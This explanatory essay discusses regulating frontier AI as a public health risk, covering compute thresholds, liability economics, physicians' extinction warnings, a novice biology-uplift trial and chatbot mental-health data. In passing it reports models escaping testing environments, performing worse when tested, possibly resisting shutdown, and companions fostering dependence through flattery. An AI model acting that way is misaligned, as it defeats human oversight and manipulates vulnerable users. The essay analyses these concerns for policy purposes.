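# Regulating frontier AI as a risk to public health and public welfare

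## What it means to regulate AI as a risk to the public

Frontier AI regulation is the body of law that governs the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some of that law protects customers. The more contested rules treat the models as a danger to the public at large, including people who never use them, and apply methods from the regulation of medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Many doctors and scientists want more of these rules, as do some legislators and AI developers. Other developers and many of their investors think such rules would do more harm than good. Most of the argument relies on a few ideas from economics and law and one unit of measurement from computing.

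### Where the frontier is

People in the field disagree on what "frontier" means. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists three kinds of definition. A relative definition covers any general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) that matches or beats the best models available at the time. A risk-based definition covers only models that could threaten public safety. A statutory definition is based on the amount of computation used in training.

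For most purposes, a frontier model can be defined relative to other models, as a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines "near" as at most twelve months behind the best available model across a wide range of general tests. A model can therefore lose its frontier status without changing, as better models become available.

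That is hard to write into a statute, since nobody knows how a model will score until someone has built it. Legislators have mostly used a compute threshold instead, which is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Training a model means running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Engineers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

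Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. One A100 would need about a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand of them would need a little over five weeks. Data centres have since grown a great deal. The research organisation Epoch AI puts GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that one Microsoft site could complete 23 runs of that size in a month. At that rate, the site would reach the EU's threshold in about 15 hours.

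Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a proxy for risk because more compute tends to bring more capability, and because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. A cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. It also tracks cost, so small firms mostly fall outside the rules. But Heim and Koessler defend it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. They think tests of what a model can do should generally determine which safeguards it needs.

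EU law uses the number in roughly this way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks if its model crosses the threshold or will cross it. The model then counts as one with "systemic risk", and the provider must test it and report serious incidents, unless it persuades the Commission that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

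The EU's training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP has become outdated. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used 46 times that amount. By about the middle of that year, Epoch had identified 33 models at or above the threshold, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The Commission must change the threshold when the state of the art requires it, but it was still 10^25 FLOP in the law as it stood on July 27, 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*).

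A harder problem is that developers can now make a model more capable after training by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, a stage called inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. The second model would fall well below the EU's threshold, and none of the threshold rules that the paper surveys attaches any duty to inference.

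### Three claims that travel together

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Factory smoke is the usual example, since neither the factory's owner nor its customers pay for the harm to the neighbours' health. A public good is something that no one can be excluded from and that one person's use does not diminish. Freedom from epidemics is a public good, since eliminating smallpox from a country protects everyone there, including those who paid nothing toward the vaccines.

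With those two terms it is possible to pull apart three claims that calls for AI regulation often run together.

One argument for regulating AI as a risk to the public is that it harms health. Schmit (2024), in *AI Governance*, calls AI a "structural determinant of health" because algorithms now influence things like who gets a bank loan and what teenagers see online. This may well be true, but it doesn't by itself show that the market has failed. People knowingly accept risks to their health when they ski or drink, and a company whose product hurts its customers will tend to lose them if they find out.

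AI can also harm third parties who never chose to use it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. The maker has less reason to spend money on the pedestrian's safety than on the passenger's, because only the passenger can shop around for a safer car. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil applies the same reasoning to a model that helps terrorists build a bioweapon. Such externalities can be financial as well as medical, as when a thief uses AI to empty a stranger's bank account.

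Another argument is that AI safety is a public good, which markets undersupply. Suppose a developer finds a way to train a model not to help with bioweapons and publishes the method. Every rival can use it for free, and the whole population is safer, but only the developer has paid for the research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) counts these spillovers among the main reasons AI firms spend too little on safety research. Making each firm pay for its own accidents would not fully solve this, because the firm would still earn nothing for preventing accidents at other companies.

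These claims are easy to conflate. A 2023 commentary from Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute discusses medical misdiagnosis, a chatbot's dieting tips on an eating-disorder helpline, and open letters about human extinction within a few paragraphs, and treats them all as a single case for protecting public health by law. But evidence that chatbots give bad dieting advice is of very little use in judging the risk from bioweapons. The remedies differ too. Warnings and age limits might protect users, but they do nothing for bystanders such as pedestrians, and shared research probably needs public money or a duty that binds every developer.

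### A release that pays the firm and costs everyone else

The following example, in which every figure is invented, illustrates how far a firm's interests can diverge from the public's. A developer has a new model ready. Releasing it would earn the firm $2 billion and bring its users another $3 billion in benefits, but the release also has a 0.1% chance of leading to a catastrophe that costs outsiders $10 trillion.

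The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. For society, that is 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10 billion. The release brings $5 billion in benefits, so it leaves society $5 billion worse off on average. But a firm can't lose more than it owns, and this one owns $500 billion in assets. Its expected loss is 0.1% of that, or $0.5 billion, which is less than the $2 billion it would earn, so it releases the model.

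On these numbers, the firm would keep releasing until the chance of catastrophe reached 0.4%, while society would want it to stop at 0.05%. The gap also leads the firm to take too little care. If the firm did $1 billion of extra safety work that cut the danger by nine-tenths, society could expect to gain $3 billion from the release. But the firm would be spending $1 billion to save itself $0.45 billion, so it would skip the work.

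The economist Steven Shavell explained the theory behind this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). People are "judgment proof" when they cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Shavell points out that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that leads to $100,000 of liability exactly like one that leads to $30,000. For the same reason, an electric utility with $100 million in assets could build a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage and then spend too little on running it safely. Insurance doesn't automatically help, because much of the premium would cover losses the utility would never have had to pay. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) raises the same concern in arguing that governments should not leave frontier AI to self-regulation.

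It is less clear how much the judgment-proof problem matters for actual AI companies. Trout asked whether they could pay $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company, and concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while many startups could not. Trout was surprised to find that this problem was not the main one. Trout's intuition is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash on hand, and that the race for market share and the overconfidence of young firms matter more. That seems right for a $20 billion accident. It is less convincing for the invented example, where the harm is 500 times as large and about nine times the combined surplus of US property and casualty insurers.

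Two other objections to the example are stronger. First, it leaves out benefits to outsiders. If the model's medical discoveries were worth $5 billion to people who never paid for it, the release would break even. Second, the whole result depends on the 0.1% figure, which nobody knows how to measure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet quantified reliability standards, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give robust numerical assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. If no one can establish the number, it matters a great deal who had the burden of establishing it.

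### The regulator's tools, and who has to prove what

A regulator can step in at several points in a model's life. Waiting gives it more information to act on, but some harm may already have happened by then.

The first rules to apply are those for development, which cover a model while it is still in training or in use only inside the company. They can require the developer to guard the model against theft, test it during development or tell the government that it exists. Normally the regulator has to show that a developer broke the rule. The EU's compute threshold is a partial exception, because a provider whose model meets it has to argue that it should be exempt. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies that the AI Act may cover models they never release to the public.

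Under prior approval, a product may not be sold until a regulator approves it. The burden of proof is on the developer, so the product stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive. *Certified Safe* (2024), which outlines such a system for frontier AI, bases much of its case on competition. It argues that the reward for being first to build economically valuable general AI is so large that developers have reason to skimp on safety and release early.

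Conformity assessment is narrower in scope, requiring the developer to show that the product meets a set list of requirements. Sometimes an outside body checks this. In other cases the developer checks its own work and keeps the file, leaving the regulator to find any fault later. Both approaches need a list worth checking against, which is a problem for AI. Bengio and colleagues report that many benchmarks fail to measure the abilities they are meant to, and that models in experiments have sometimes performed worse when tested than in other settings.

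In post-market surveillance, the regulator collects reports of harm after a product's release and can order the maker to correct or withdraw it. The maker has to report problems, but the regulator generally has to justify a recall. The European Commission gained powers of this sort on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A recall can work for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it mostly can't for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because people already have copies.

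Liability applies after harm has occurred, and the injured person has to prove the damage and show that the developer caused it. Under a negligence rule, but not under strict liability, they must also show that the developer took too little care. Causation may be hard to prove when one company trained the model, another built an app on it and a user typed in the request.

Weil nonetheless considers liability the most direct answer to the externality, since it makes developers pay for the risks they create. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, writing in Lawfare, give liability a subsidiary role and would probably choose administrative regulation if they could have only one of the two. Weil has a good case for harms that a firm can afford to compensate, but a firm could not cover a $10 trillion catastrophe by itself. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would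 make frontier AI firms jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them cannot pay, which would give each firm a reason to care how careful its rivals are.

### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who decides whether a product may go on sale can err by approving a dangerous product or by delaying a useful one. Better evidence reduces both errors, but with the same evidence, a stricter decision-maker can approve fewer dangerous products only by delaying more useful ones. The burden of proof determines what happens to doubtful products. They stay off the market if the law requires prior approval, but can be sold if it relies on liability.

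If there were a thousand releases like the invented one described earlier, one of them would end in the $10 trillion catastrophe. A regulator has a test that catches a dangerous model nine times in ten but also wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. Blocking about 50 harmless models loses $250 billion in benefits, but the chance of catching the dangerous one saves $9 trillion on average, so the test is well worth having. If the catastrophe would cost only $100 billion, the average saving falls to $90 billion and the same test does more harm than good. Much of the quarrel over regulating AI is similarly about the size of the disaster. People who expect trillion-dollar disasters and people who expect ordinary accidents can agree on how good a test is and still reasonably disagree about whether to require it.

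A government that acts early on AI may lock in rules that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Regulators get more blame for allowing a dangerous product than for delaying a beneficial one, because reporters can find and interview the victims of a dangerous product, while most of the people a delayed product would have helped never learn that it could have. Critics of medicines regulators have therefore had to estimate how many such people there are.

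## Doctors and scientists who call advanced AI a threat to public health

Many of the doctors who want AI regulated are worried about something much larger than misdiagnosis. Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) made the case in *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, published in BMJ Global Health, where they singled out threats from politics, war and work. They also mentioned clinical errors. In one example, which the Taipei Times (2023) picked out, an AI-driven pulse oximeter overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, so those short of oxygen got too little treatment. Two of the five authors held senior posts in International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons.

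The political threat starts with AI's ability to sort huge collections of personal data. BMJ Group's press release *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D* cites elections in Kenya, the United States and France as cases of manipulation, and reports that at least 75 countries besides China are expanding AI surveillance. The harm to health is indirect. Manipulation and faked videos erode trust, distrust feeds social conflict, and conflict makes people ill or kills them. Each step is plausible, but the harm depends on all of them happening, and attempts to swing an election with AI don't necessarily succeed.

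The link between AI and harm is very direct for lethal autonomous weapons, which find and attack people without human supervision. The authors warn that armies could mass-produce these weapons cheaply, mount them on drones and kill "at an industrial scale".

The third threat is unemployment. The authors cite estimates that AI will eliminate tens to hundreds of millions of jobs over a decade, and doctors have long known that people without work tend to be in worse health. This is partly because sick people lose their jobs. The authors also concede that policy might break the link between unemployment and illness, which would make this partly a problem for the welfare state.

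According to the paper's abstract, all three threats come from the misuse of "narrow" AI, which handles a limited range of tasks. But Becker's Hospital Review's *AI may pose ‘existential threat,’ physicians warn in BMJ* describes the paper's proposed moratorium as a halt to "self-improving artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a hypothetical machine that could learn and do everything a person can. The journal's press release describes a broader halt to AI research until governments regulate it properly.

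The three threats do very little to support the moratorium, because a ban on self-improving AI would leave today's drones and surveillance cameras in use. The moratorium depends on a separate argument, that a machine far more intelligent than people, with access to weapons, vehicles and the internet, could harm or subjugate them whether or not anyone intended it.

### Extinction alongside pandemics

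Later that month the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Fortune (2023) reported that hundreds of experts had signed it, with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at the top of the list. *Research on artificial intelligence, machine and deep learning in medicine* notes that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, also signed.

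The 22-word statement doesn't mention regulation or any other remedy, although Fortune described it as a call for urgent regulation. The omission probably helped it get signatures, because a chief executive can sincerely agree that extinction would be a disaster and still oppose every bill meant to prevent it.

In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and issued a statement calling AI safety a global public good. The signatories, who included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, asked states to agree on emergency plans. They also wanted developers to demonstrate the safety of any model above certain capability thresholds, and they called for independent research on safety and on ways for countries to verify each other's compliance.

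"AI safety" here covers two different goods. One is safety research, which a single laboratory can supply by publishing it and a government can fund on its own. The other is freedom from an AI catastrophe, which depends on the least careful developer anywhere, much as the eradication of smallpox was incomplete while the virus was still spreading in one country. This protection requires rules that reach every country with a frontier lab, which are much harder to get.

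### Public health tools for ordinary AI

Schmit drew a very different lesson from public health, that of harm reduction, in the same paper that called AI a structural determinant of health. Harm reduction is the thinking behind needle exchanges, and it holds that a workable measure that prevents some harm may be better than an ideal one that nobody can carry out. Schmit thinks AI statutes would go out of date too quickly to be ideal in practice, and would start with "soft law", meaning standards that are often voluntary and that an industry can revise quickly. Regulators could then give those standards some force, as American regulators already do with hospitals by relying on the accreditation standards of a private body, the Joint Commission.

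This soft-law approach is close to the opposite of a moratorium, and the people proposing it are equally committed to public health. It suits a biased staffing tool quite well but suits catastrophic risks badly, because a firm gains most from ignoring a voluntary rule in those cases, and Schmit admits that soft law is weak on enforcement.

The paper borrows three other ideas. Research on social determinants of health (the conditions in which people live and work) can help measure harms that otherwise seem subjective. Racial discrimination measurably damages health, for example, so a hospital considering a biased but efficient scheduling program can count the bias as a harm to health. Public health ethics deals with conflicts between individuals and groups. Asking each patient for consent is a poor way to decide whether a country may use everyone's records to track an epidemic, and Schmit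 sees the same problem in AI that relies on the data of whole populations. One Health, an approach that treats human, animal and environmental health as connected, gives a reason not to write AI rules one industry at a time, since such rules could stop doctors, vets and farmers from pooling the data they need to track antibiotic resistance.

Few people writing AI standards had addressed any of this. Schmit cites a review of 638 soft-law frameworks that sorted their contents into 78 themes. Five of the themes concerned health, but none concerned public health.

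### Louder calls in 2025 and 2026

Richard Armitage, a British general practitioner, complained in 2025 that health professionals had paid "almost no regard" to artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial general intelligence* (Armitage, 2025) describes two dangers. People could misuse AGI to tamper with medical records and patient monitors, turn the public against vaccines or design pathogens. Or the system could be misaligned, pursuing goals in ways its makers would reject. Armitage imagines a system that quarantines everybody because it was told to control infectious disease. A misaligned system might also resist being switched off, and Armitage thinks people would probably be unable to reverse its behaviour once it had enough autonomy. *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025), published in a medical journal that September, makes the same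 case.

Armitage says doctors have the credibility to lead on this and points to the physicians' campaign against nuclear war, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. The precedent only partly applies. Doctors know what burns and radiation do to people and what happens to a city without hospitals, and they can speak with the same authority about the effects of an engineered epidemic. But medical training doesn't prepare them to judge the disputed part of the argument, which is whether a computer will resist shutdown.

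By the autumn of 2026 campaigners could cite incidents as well as scenarios. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that their models had broken out of testing environments, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a warning about extinction. Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, called recent cybersecurity incidents a preview of losing control of AI. A week later he told the news agency AFP that the world needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms (RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026)). Such incidents matter even if nobody falls ill, which is also why aviation authorities study near misses, but they are much more relevant to computer security than to medicine.

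The same month, Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men had almost unlimited power over AI and asked for international red lines, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). He then called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" in an open letter on September 14 (Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026)).

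In an October article in the Financial Times, one of the scientists whom journalists call the godfathers of AI argued that governments should approach AI like "other critical technologies including medicine, aviation, and nuclear energy" (Rao (2026), in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*). Rao also reported that the White House showed little interest. All three industries need official permission before they put a new drug, airliner or reactor into service, so the comparison amounts to a case for prior approval. In a narrower proposal that month, Bengio, Hinton and more than 400 colleagues asked for models capable of hacking to be cut off from the internet by default (Kervin (2026), in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*).

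### Can AI help a beginner make a virus?

The threat of biological weapons is the part of the fear of extinction that researchers can test. Fortune quotes Hinton as warning that misuse of AI "may happen very soon with viruses". If he is right, people with little training should get further in a laboratory when they can consult a good model.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial in the summer of 2025 to test whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology. They recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates and nearly all with minimal laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and gave the other 76 the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks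 modelled on reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The tasks were measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus (a type used in gene therapy) and measuring RNA. The organisers gave them safety training but no protocols, and the models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests.

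Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Only nine people succeeded, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few successes, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

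Most of the other measurements leaned toward the AI group. In that group, 68.8% grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

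The trial therefore puts a rough upper limit on how much the models of mid-2025 helped beginners who had taken a four-hour course in using them, but not on how much the models of late 2026 could help. A better model would stop making mistakes such as a wrong DNA sequence, but it may help much less with keeping cells free of contamination, which takes practised manual skill. The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who can tell when a model is wrong. However, its participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to join the steps into one project, so a real amateur would face more obstacles. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst-case estimate.

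Even a modest effect might matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an amateur starting an epidemic that kills ten million people is one in 1,000 each year. If AI multiplied that chance by 1.4, it would add 4,000 expected deaths a year. If the original chance were one in a million, the same multiplier would add four. The trial roughly measured the multiplier, but nobody has a good estimate of the original chance.

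Developers have been more cautious than the trial alone would require. One of the models available to participants was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May 2025 under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical background make such weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as reaching the lower of its two thresholds, for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability ahead of time. These ratings are a useful record of what a company is worried about, but they are not independent and don't show how many amateurs would succeed.

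### A diagnosis without cases

One complaint about the health argument is that it covers everything. If elections, drones and unemployment are all threats to health, so is almost every major political question. Schmit uses a definition of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, and by that definition a bad housing law is a threat too. Public health researchers would answer that it is, and that their field has worked on slums and sewers for well over a century. That seems a good defence of the research, but it helps legislators less, because a health agency can't do much about a forged election video.

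The lack of epidemiological evidence is a more serious problem. Epidemiologists usually compare people who were exposed to something with people who weren't, and count who got sick. They can't do that for human extinction because there are no cases to count. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) instead describes three ways AI might lead to extinction: more powerful warfare, dangerous science that advances faster than governance, and loss of control over AGI. This is a reasonable way to organise the worry, but it doesn't show how probable extinction is.

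Medical journals have sometimes made uncertain estimates about AI look firmer than they are. *Artificial intelligence challenges in the face of biological threats* (2024) cites the philosopher Toby Ord for a 16.67% probability of existential catastrophe. Ord's figure was one in six, a personal estimate that covered every cause over the next hundred years. Converting it to a percentage with two decimal places made it look more precise. Armitage's forecasts are also less firm than they look. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave an even chance of AGI by 2060, but those surveyed in 2023 gave an even chance by 2047. The 2023 respondents also gave an even chance of full automation of labour by 2116, which is odd because a machine that can match people at everything should be able to do their jobs.

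In 1854 the physician John Snow mapped cholera deaths around a London water pump and persuaded officials to remove its handle, although he couldn't show what in the water caused the deaths. People who warn about extinction from AI have a proposed mechanism but no deaths to map. The escapes from test environments are some evidence that part of the mechanism is real, but they don't show how likely the rest of it is.

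Bhide (2024), in *The Boring Truth About AI*, objects that transformative technologies develop gradually and that AI is more like telephones or vaccines than nuclear weapons. Models have since improved faster than this suggests. Bhide may still be right that other industries adopt them slowly, but slow adoption would do little to reduce the danger from a model that escapes during testing.

Others worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting, such as some chatbot users, or patients with darker skin whose oximeters give inaccurate readings. Schmit spends half a sentence on "apocalyptic scenarios" and then turns to "insidious" effects like widening inequality. The worry has some basis, since legislators have limited time. But testing a model for biological risks doesn't stop anyone from testing an oximeter on darker skin. Federspiel and colleagues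 wrote about both oximeters and superintelligence in the same paper, and Türk's letter called for action on existing harms as well as on autonomous models.

The usual reply to the lack of evidence is to argue for precaution. A column in the Irish Times, *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026), accepts that slowing innovation will be hard but calls it the right decision. People can't learn from extinction and do better next time, as they can after an ordinary disaster. Critics can answer that delay also causes irreversible harm when patients die waiting for a drug.

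The precautionary argument can justify measures that do great harm if they reduce the risk of extinction even slightly. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. Suppose a moratorium delayed a complete cure by one year and did no other harm. Counting only people alive today, it would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about one in 800. Many of the scientists who signed the 2023 statement would probably say that the risk from AI is higher than that. But no one can currently tell a risk of one in 800 from one in 80,000, and at one in 80,000 the same moratorium would cause about a hundred times as many deaths as it prevented. Precautions that do little harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary are much easier to defend, and denying internet access by default to models capable of hacking is probably one of them.

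## Chatbots and AI companions as a population health risk

Public health methods suit the risks from chatbots better than most other AI risks, such as human extinction, because there are cases to count. A chatbot company can, for example, count the users who talk about suicide. Some of the people at risk use general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and others use AI companions, chatbots that play a friend, partner or fictional character, often for months. In *AI can be a transformative health tool. It can also cause harm*, the epidemiologist Jay Varma thinks the chance of an extinction-level event is low and worries more, for now, about the effect of chatbots on mental health and suicide.

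### Small risks and large numbers

In the 1980s the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at large risk. He called this the "prevention paradox". In one of his examples, each mother under 30 had a very low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but younger mothers had so many babies that they accounted for half the cases. Mothers aged 40 and over accounted for only 13%. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* also gives the example of moderate drinkers, who account for most alcohol-related disease because there are so many of them.

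An example with invented numbers shows how the paradox might apply to a chatbot. An app has 800 million users, one million of whom are in severe distress. Each year, it causes one extra suicide per 1,000 distressed users and one per 100,000 other users. That is 1,000 extra deaths among distressed users and about 8,000 among the others, so even a perfect system for helping distressed users would prevent only about one-ninth of the deaths. But if the app caused one extra suicide per million other users, about 800 of them would die, and the same system would prevent more than half of all the extra deaths.

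Rose distinguished between protecting the people at highest risk and lowering the risk for the whole population. A chatbot company protects those at highest risk when it spots suicidal messages and offers a helpline, and it lowers the risk for the whole population when it makes the product less flattering for everyone. Rose also saw the drawback of population-wide measures, which *Combating Disease Mongering* argues later enthusiasts forgot. According to the paper, everyone is exposed to the side effects, but each person has only a small chance of benefiting. A daily time limit for all teenagers, for example, will cut off some who were revising for an exam.

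The same arithmetic applies to benefits. If the imaginary app lowered everyone's risk by one in 100,000, it would save about 8,000 lives a year, though nobody could identify the people it saved.

### What OpenAI counted

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI published only percentages, but the Australian Psychological Society applied them to a figure of 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't simply be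 added together. With a billion users, 0.15% would be 1.5 million people, although the percentage may well have changed since October 2025.

These counts depend heavily on how well OpenAI's detection works. The company compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 800,000 of the 800 million users were planning suicide, and the system caught 80% of them while wrongly flagging 0.07% of everyone else, it would flag 640,000 people correctly and about 560,000 wrongly, for the same total of 1.2 million. OpenAI gave no error rates with its estimates, so the true number could be much lower. It could also be higher, since people can plan suicide without telling ChatGPT.

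Even a perfect count wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health for 2023, about 1.4% of American adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If those plans lasted five or six weeks on average, about 0.15% of adults would have had one in any given week, which matches OpenAI's figure. The match proves very little, because the five or six weeks is a guess and most ChatGPT users aren't American. But it shows that OpenAI's figure is compatible with ChatGPT having no effect on suicidal planning, as well as with ChatGPT increasing or reducing it.

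To measure how chatbots affect health, researchers need to compare people who use them with similar people who don't, and that is getting harder. Rose observed that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing individuals would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Chatbot use is also becoming widespread, with one survey finding that 64% of teenagers use them. Teenagers who avoid chatbots may soon be too unusual to make a useful control group.

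Comparing people who used different versions of the same chatbot might be more informative. OpenAI has the data for this, but the results it published in October 2025 were about the model's replies. It estimated that an update to GPT-5, then the default model, had reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations about suicide and by about 80% in those suggesting emotional reliance. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide, the updated model met the guidelines 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared it with the older GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesired answers on that subject, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across all the subjects they rated. The replies probably improved, but OpenAI wrote the guidelines itself, and none of these figures measure whether users were safer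 afterwards.

### What the trials found

Randomized trials are better at separating cause from effect. In 2025, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published an encouraging one in the journal NEJM AI, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them could use Therabot, a generative chatbot the researchers had built for therapy, while the other 104 stayed on a waiting list. Average depression scores fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. The effect was large, but people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which tends to make any treatment look better. Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations, so the result is weak evidence about a companion that a lonely teenager uses unsupervised.

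Fang and colleagues at MIT worked with OpenAI on a trial of more ordinary use, also published in 2025. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it, and spent less time socialising. This is a correlation, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but not the amount of use, so lonelier people may have talked to ChatGPT more. The trial also can't show whether people would have been less lonely without a chatbot, because everyone in it had one.

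Neither trial could have detected an effect on suicide, because suicide is too rare. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. To reliably detect a rise to 15 in 100,000, researchers would need more than 20 million people in each group of a year-long trial. In a country of 340 million, that rise would mean 3,400 more deaths a year. A chatbot could therefore do serious harm that no feasible trial would find. Regulators will probably have to rely on less direct evidence, such as trials that measure loneliness or records of what happened after a company changed its product. When California legislators took up the subject again in 2026, an analysis for the State Senate described the full effects of replacing human connection with generative AI as unknown.

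### The Brookings proposal

Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) argues that American law wrongly treats AI companions as information technology. Makers of drugs and medical devices have to test their products before selling them, and the government can take dangerous ones off the market. Makers of information technology can mostly release a product first and learn its effects afterward. The article argues that the country has already made this mistake with social media and is about to repeat it with companions.

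The article describes three kinds of harm to children. Companions may lack the guardrails to stop them from encouraging suicide or sexually exploiting a teenager. They may also be addictive by design, with constant flattery and declarations of love that keep people talking. Finally, a companion that is always available and never judges may replace real friendships before a teenager has had many. According to the article, 15% of teenagers use chatbots for companionship and 18% for advice on personal issues.

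Companies could deal with missing guardrails by detecting and responding to suicidal messages. Brookings discusses two remedies for addictive design: regular reminders that the bot isn't human, and a "duty of loyalty" that would forbid companies to foster emotional dependence. The only measure it thinks would address all three harms is a ban on AI companions for under-18s, as in the GUARD Act, a bill before the US Congress.

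The proposal would mainly move the burden of proof to the companies. Brookings admits that studies of companions are only just emerging, so this change would settle the matter for now.

Banning under-18s from using a bot that tells a 12-year-old it loves them seems reasonable, since little is lost if the child can't use it. But medicine is an awkward model for the ban. Drug regulators weigh benefits against harms and often approve dangerous drugs for patients who need them, whereas a rule that nobody under 18 may have a product is more like the law on alcohol. The externality argument for regulation doesn't apply well here either, because the people most at risk are the users themselves. The case depends on children and people in a crisis being unable to judge the risk for themselves, so it is much weaker for most adults.

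### What the states have done

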